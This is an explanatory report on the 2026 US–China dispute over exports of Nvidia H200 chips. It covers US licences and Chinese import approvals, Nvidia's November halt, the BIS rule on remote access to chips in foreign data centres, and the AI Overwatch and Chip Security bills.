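From about March, the main obstacle was China's refusal to allow deliveries. BIS approved most of Nvidia's licences over the next ten weeks, but deliveries didn't begin in earnest until the Chinese government changed its position in July. From then until October, a typical delivery was 10,000 chips, far below the US limit. Only China's limited approvals and, for chips sent to Hong Kong, a lack of space and power can explain why ByteDance and Tencent didn't get more.

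| Period | US licences | Chinese approvals | Binding limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to early March | A small number of chips | No imports in practice | Both governments |
| March to early July | About 580,000 Nvidia chips by 11 May | Almost no imports | China's approvals |
| July to October | 75,000 or more for each large buyer | About 10,000 for each large buyer | China's approvals |

After July, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of chips in a single quarter with the American conditions still in force, although it had complained that those conditions might deter Chinese companies from buying any H200s. The conditions may have put off some buyers, but they weren't the reason sales had earlier been zero.

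Weak demand is an even less likely explanation. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne. That is roughly $900,000, or over $110,000 per chip, including the rest of the server, though buyers may not have paid that much. Still, if companies had lost interest in the H200, its price wouldn't have tripled while Nvidia had half a million of them to sell. The most likely explanation is that mainland buyers couldn't get those chips.

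ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with US export rules. At list price, the orders came to more than $35 billion, enough to buy about 1.3 million H200s at $27,000 each. The companies may have ordered more than they expected to receive, and the cards aren't a substitute for H200s in large-scale training. But the orders make it unlikely that the three companies stopped at 10,000 H200s each because they had no use for more.

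Demand probably did set the limit for some smaller buyers, such as the carmaker BYD with its 4,000 approved chips.

The US cap would have constrained the large companies only if China had approved many more chips. Even if Beijing had approved all 200,000 chips it was considering in July, a single company would have needed more than 37.5% of them to exceed an allowance of 75,000.

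## Nvidia's halt and the tighter US rules of November and December 2026

In mid-November 2026, Nvidia stopped sending H200s to China, and the US government began to regulate the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to put stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill.

### Why did Nvidia stop?

On 17 November, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on an earnings call that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper chips to China. Its revenue forecast included no such sales. Kress gave no reason and didn't say whether Nvidia would resume shipments, according to AsiaOne. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes only a general remark by Harvey Jones, Nvidia's first chair, that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace".

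The forecast alone would be weak evidence of a halt, because Nvidia also left China out of its August forecast and then sold $2.4 billion of Hopper products there. Kress's statement is more definite, but it covers only Nvidia's own shipments. Distributors that already had H200s may still have been delivering them.

About 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, so Nvidia hadn't run out of chips. The simplest explanation is that it had filled the orders China had approved. Chinese officials had let several large companies buy about 10,000 each, and Nvidia would have had to wait for another approval before delivering more. But in May Kress had openly said that Nvidia didn't know whether China would allow imports. Given her silence in November, the halt may have had another reason, such as caution during a US investigation.

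Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). US officials also suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, of passing on Nvidia chips, which the company denies, according to the same article. By 29 November Huang was back after Trump had vouched for him, and federal investigators were examining whether chips had been unlawfully rerouted, according to *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026).

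### Are the licences still valid?

Nvidia's licences probably remain valid. An export licence normally lasts four years whether or not the exporter uses it, and nothing in Kress's statement suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had withdrawn Nvidia's. In early December, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China in Must-Pass* (Faisal, 2026) still described the H200 as a chip that Washington allows into China case by case. If the licences are still valid, Nvidia could resume deliveries as soon as China approved more purchases. Their status is uncertain because BIS can suspend a licence without notice and the law keeps licensing details confidential.

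Kress spoke only for Nvidia, and it isn't clear that AMD had any shipments to stop. By 11 May, BIS had approved 300,000 AMD chips and recorded none as shipped. No deliveries appear to have been publicly reported since.

### Why renting weakens a cap on purchases

The proposed limit of 75,000 H200s covers the chips a Chinese company buys. Until November 2026, a company could also rent American chips in a foreign-owned data centre abroad, including Blackwells that US rules barred it from buying.

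This was legal because BIS had concluded that its export rules didn't cover providing computing power over a network. It took that position in a 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The chips stay in Malaysia or Singapore, and the customer in China sends instructions and receives the results.

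A Chinese company can get far more computing power by renting chips than the cap lets it buy. The combined total processing performance (TPP) of 75,000 H200s is about 1.2 billion. If the company also rented 75,000 Blackwell B200s abroad, it would have a TPP of about 3.9 billion, more than three times as much, while staying within the limit.

Renting on this scale is expensive, but the largest Chinese companies could afford it. The B300, a newer Blackwell chip, rented for $7.19 an hour in late November, according to a price index cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The B300 is about as fast as the B200 at 16-bit arithmetic, so roughly 33,000 of them would match 75,000 H200s. Renting that many for a year at the index price would cost about $2.1 billion, close to the $2 billion price of buying 75,000 H200s. The H200s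 would last for several years, but the buyer would also have to pay for a data centre and electricity.

Chinese companies reportedly used this route. The New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia (cited in Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*).

In July, White House science director Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, of using Blackwell-generation GB300 chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that he also accused the company of acquiring servers containing GB300s and breaking US export rules. Moonshot didn't respond to requests for comment. Buying the servers without a licence would have been a violation, but the BIS opinions treated renting time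 on someone else's servers differently. Moonshot could therefore have had access to some of the world's best chips without using any of an H200 allowance.

### What the November rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it applied immediately, although the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

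In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS credited the rule's text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at CFR said, according to Stan. BIS's leaders had pressed for faster H200 approvals, and the credit may mean that they wanted to distance themselves from the rule.

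The rule's main requirement is that exporters get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre abroad that they know will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to a Chinese company. The requirement covers any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China and Hong Kong. It also covers indirect access, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by renting through an intermediary.

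"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), a law firm's briefing. Dividing by the TPP of each chip gives the number that a data centre could provide without a licence:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H200s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 330 B200s

The threshold is therefore about 1% of the proposed cap on purchases, and 760 H200s would need about one megawatt of power. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, they could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly 70% of what DeepSeek used to train its V3 model in 2024. A small Chinese company can still rent enough computing power for useful research, but a developer of leading models would quickly exceed the threshold.

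The rule also covers changes in how the chips are used after they arrive. If a data centre in Johor first serves Malaysian banks and later rents more than 12 million TPP to Tencent, its owner or operator needs a licence for the new use. Data centres that already provided this much to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions".

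That threat should carry some weight, because a data centre company usually wants to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips too, and losing access to them could ruin its business.

### The exemption for recommender systems

The licence requirement doesn't apply to "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which videos or products to show each user. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasons that these systems don't pose the same threat to national security as advanced AI models.

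ByteDance and Alibaba could benefit a great deal from the exemption, because TikTok's video feed and Alibaba's online shops depend on recommendations. Without it, the rule could have disrupted ordinary apps used by people outside China.

A recommender system can run on the same chips as a language model, so a company could rent 5,000 B200s for recommendations and use them at night to train a language model. The data centre's operator would have to notice the change, which is hard if it can't see what its customers are running. Developers are also building recommender systems that increasingly resemble language models, so even an honest company may not always know which category its work falls into.

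### Five more countries

A second requirement covers all exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them. According to the rule, these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sent there are more likely to end up with someone other than the intended user.

Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if BIS receives the required reports, which Stan says are monthly. This lets Microsoft or Amazon keep building in Malaysia without a licence for each shipment, while a Malaysian or Singaporean competitor has to apply. The exemption doesn't cover renting to Chinese companies, so an American cloud company in Johor would still need a licence to provide one of them with more than 12 million TPP.

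BIS will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It lists import restrictions and a worse status under US export controls among the possible consequences.

### What changes for a company with a cap

The new rule closes part of the gap between buying and renting, but the two still don't count towards the same limit.

| What the Chinese company does | US policy before 19 November | US policy from 19 November |
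|---|---|---|
| Buys H200s for use in China | Case-by-case review | Case-by-case review |
| Buys H200s for its own data centre abroad | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Rents up to 12 million TPP from a foreign data centre | No licence for the rental | No licence for the rental |
| Rents more than 12 million TPP from a foreign data centre | No licence for the rental | Case-by-case review |

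As under the January rule, Alibaba still faces a presumption of denial if it applies to put H200s in its own data centre in Malaysia. But if a Malaysian company applies to rent faster Blackwells to Alibaba, BIS will judge the application on its merits. The new rule doesn't set a maximum for such rentals, so its effect on the largest Chinese companies depends on how many licences BIS grants.

The applications should at least help officials find out how many chips a company rents. BIS could then count rented and purchased chips together when deciding whether to approve more of either. Doing so would make a cap of 75,000 H200s much stricter, but the rule doesn't require it.

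A company could also try to rent chips at many sites, each below the threshold. BIS adds up the computing power of "linked" data centres, which share work and data over a network as if they were one facility, so the sites would have to be separate. A company would need about 99 of them to rent the equivalent of 75,000 H200s. It couldn't train one large model across separate sites, though it could run finished models for users. Finding 99 suitable data centres would be inconvenient, and such an obvious attempt to avoid the rule would attract attention.

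Data centres in the United States seem to fall outside the new requirement, because it applies to chips exported or transferred abroad. If so, a Chinese company could still rent chips there without a licence under this rule, although it would have to trust an American company with its work.

### What Moonshot and Z.AI expect

Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that the company expects the gap to grow to 12 months or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power.

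Slower releases could add substantially to China's lag. A company's newest model is on average three months old if it puts out a major release every six months, and six months old if it does so every 12 months. The slower schedule would add about three months to Moonshot's average lag, even if each new model were just as close to the American leaders at release.

But Moonshot's estimate assumes a complete loss of overseas access. BIS can license rentals, and existing services can continue until February while data centres apply. Moonshot might also find more chips in China, though it would have to compete with larger companies for them. Anonymous sources reported the estimate, which is Moonshot's forecast about its own plans rather than a measurement of the rule's effect.

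Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters (weights), in November, but had fallen behind schedule before the rule took effect. One person blamed the delay partly on American companies' better defences against distillation. The new restrictions on computing could push the release into 2027.

On 23 November, Z.AI instead released GLM-5.4, which is based on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 perform as well as models three or four times its size. If that is right, better engineering can make up for some of the missing chips, and the rule may delay Chinese developers by less than Moonshot fears.

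### Objections in Malaysia and elsewhere

Malaysia has the most to lose among the five countries. It has attracted nearly $100 billion in data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister, told Bloomberg before the rule came out that tighter controls would reduce demand for AI computing at existing and new data centres in Southeast Asia. *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026), a South Korean article that cites the interview, also reports that Malaysia was considering a law to supervise data centres and their use of advanced chips.

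Malaysian trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani told data centres to comply and said the rule would give investors "clear direction". He also wanted Washington to clarify how licensing would work for companies that provide services to others. He planned to inform all 117 of Malaysia's approved data centre projects once the requirements were clear.

Johari objected to the suggestion that Malaysia was a smuggling route. He said his government had received no evidence that data centre tenants had re-exported chips in breach of US rules, and he asked for shipping documents, saying "We cannot simply accuse." But the main reason for the rule would remain even if no chips were re-exported, because Chinese companies could still train models on chips they rent in Johor.

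A few days later, Malaysia advised data centres not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies on a US blacklist, including Megaspeed, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). Malaysia was also investigating Megaspeed's local unit.

There were early signs that Chinese demand had weakened. The Business Times reported that Asian data centres were approaching American clients to replace Chinese ones. The hourly price of a B300 had fallen 7% from $7.72 at the end of October, though new supply could also explain a drop of that size.

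The law firm Morrison Foerster raises a different objection, that the rule contains "contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centres that served Chinese companies in the past. BIS had told the industry in earlier opinions that its rules didn't cover remote access, so a company that relied on that advice could reasonably complain if officials now treated its past business as suspect. Morrison Foerster also advises clients to comment on the 12-million threshold and on how BIS will decide which data centres are linked.

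### The AI Overwatch Act

Congress began trying to limit chip sales before the January rule. In December 2025, lawmakers removed from that year's defence bill a provision that would have required chip companies to serve American customers before foreign ones. Members of both parties had supported the provision, but Nvidia opposed it. The January rule's certification about American orders was a weaker version of that requirement.

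The next attempt was the AI Overwatch Act, sponsored by Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The committee approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. The bill sets two levels of chip performance. Exports of chips above the lower level need a licence, and the government can't approve exports of chips above the higher level to countries of concern.

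The committee's version would have let Congress stop individual licences by passing a joint resolution, much as it can try to stop arms sales, but it wouldn't have banned the H200. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said he would have preferred a ban on H200 sales, but that the bill would delay sales and let Congress review them. He had introduced a separate bill in December 2025 to prohibit H200 exports to countries of concern, but the committee hadn't taken it up.

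Congress would find it difficult to stop an H200 licence, because the president can veto a joint resolution and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Trump had approved the sales himself, so he would probably use his veto. The review would still let Congress learn about licences before the chips left. In 2026, the approvals of up to 75,000 chips became public six months after they were granted.

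David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, opposed the bill and endorsed a post arguing that it would handicap Trump's ability to position the US against China. Mast answered that Sacks could advise the president to sell H200s if he wanted, but "I advise the opposite." Darrell Issa, a Republican who voted "present", thought that Congress made a poor regulator and that a review at the end of the licensing process could hold up production. He suggested moving the review to the beginning.

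Issa's concern is reasonable for a company that must reserve factory capacity months ahead, but it applies less to the H200s in 2026, because Nvidia already had hundreds of thousands in stock. An early review would also give Congress less to judge, since BIS might not yet have settled the quantity or the conditions.

Despite the 42–2 vote, committee members disagreed about the H200. Democrats proposed a statement that selling H200s to China endangers US national security. The committee rejected it along party lines, even though Mast himself opposed the sales. Many Republicans were evidently unwilling to criticise a decision Trump had already made, though they would limit his future ones.

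### The Chip Security Act

On 26 March, the same committee approved the Chip Security Act, Republican congressman Bill Huizenga's bill to combat smuggling. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) says the bill would require the Commerce Department to establish security mechanisms for advanced chips sold abroad. Supporters particularly want location verification, so officials can tell whether a chip is where the exporter said it would be.

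The bill would make it harder for a Chinese company to pass some of its H200s to another buyer, which would help BIS enforce a per-customer limit. It wouldn't reduce the number of H200s the company could buy, and location checks wouldn't detect a military supplier that rented remote access to the chips.

The Chinese government might also refuse chips with such a mechanism, which could stop some exports. It had already objected to alleged backdoors in the H20, and a US law requiring H200s to report their location would give it much more reason for concern.

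### The defence bill

In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add three export-control measures, including the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, to the next annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Attaching the measures to this bill greatly improved their chances of becoming law, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century and presidents are reluctant to veto one.

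Nvidia and AMD lobbied the Trump administration in September to remove or soften the controls, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren warned that the companies' profits could override national security and wanted Trump to confirm that Huang wouldn't take part in negotiations with China. Warren, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and Senator Andy Kim held a news conference about Trump's meeting with Xi on 23 September, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

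By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Leaders of the two chambers then had to agree on a common text. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the export controls needed, and he gave it on 3 December, Faisal reported.

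| Proposal | Effect on H200 sales | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Sales could continue case by case; the House committee's version let Congress try to block licences | Leaders agreed to include it in the defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | No limit on numbers, but new security mechanisms such as location checks | Probably one of the three measures going into the defence bill |
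| Meeks's bill | A ban | No sign that it would go into the defence bill |

The version of the AI Overwatch Act that leaders agreed to add would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. In January, Meeks had expected the ban to last at least two years. The ban would change little at first, since the Trump administration was already refusing to sell Blackwells to China. But Trump could no longer offer Blackwells in negotiations with Xi, and the H200 would remain about the best chip that Chinese companies could legally buy from Nvidia.

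It isn't yet certain whether Congress will be able to review H200 licences, because leaders hadn't released the final text when Scott gave his approval. For the H200, this review power matters more than the Blackwell ban, because without congressional review BIS could keep approving 75,000 chips per company much as it did in the spring.

Huang testified before Scott's committee the same day. Senator Jim Banks, the Republican who leads the effort in the Senate, called it the most bipartisan hearing he had ever taken part in and said it showed why Congress had to pass the controls now. He cited a survey as showing that over 60% of Americans opposed sending China the best chips, but 57% supported strict limits on such sales and 36% opposed them, according to Prokerala's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). A larger share, 64%, thought chip trade policy should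 prioritize keeping China from gaining a military advantage in AI. In remarks his office released on 6 December, Banks was still urging the Senate to pass the bill.
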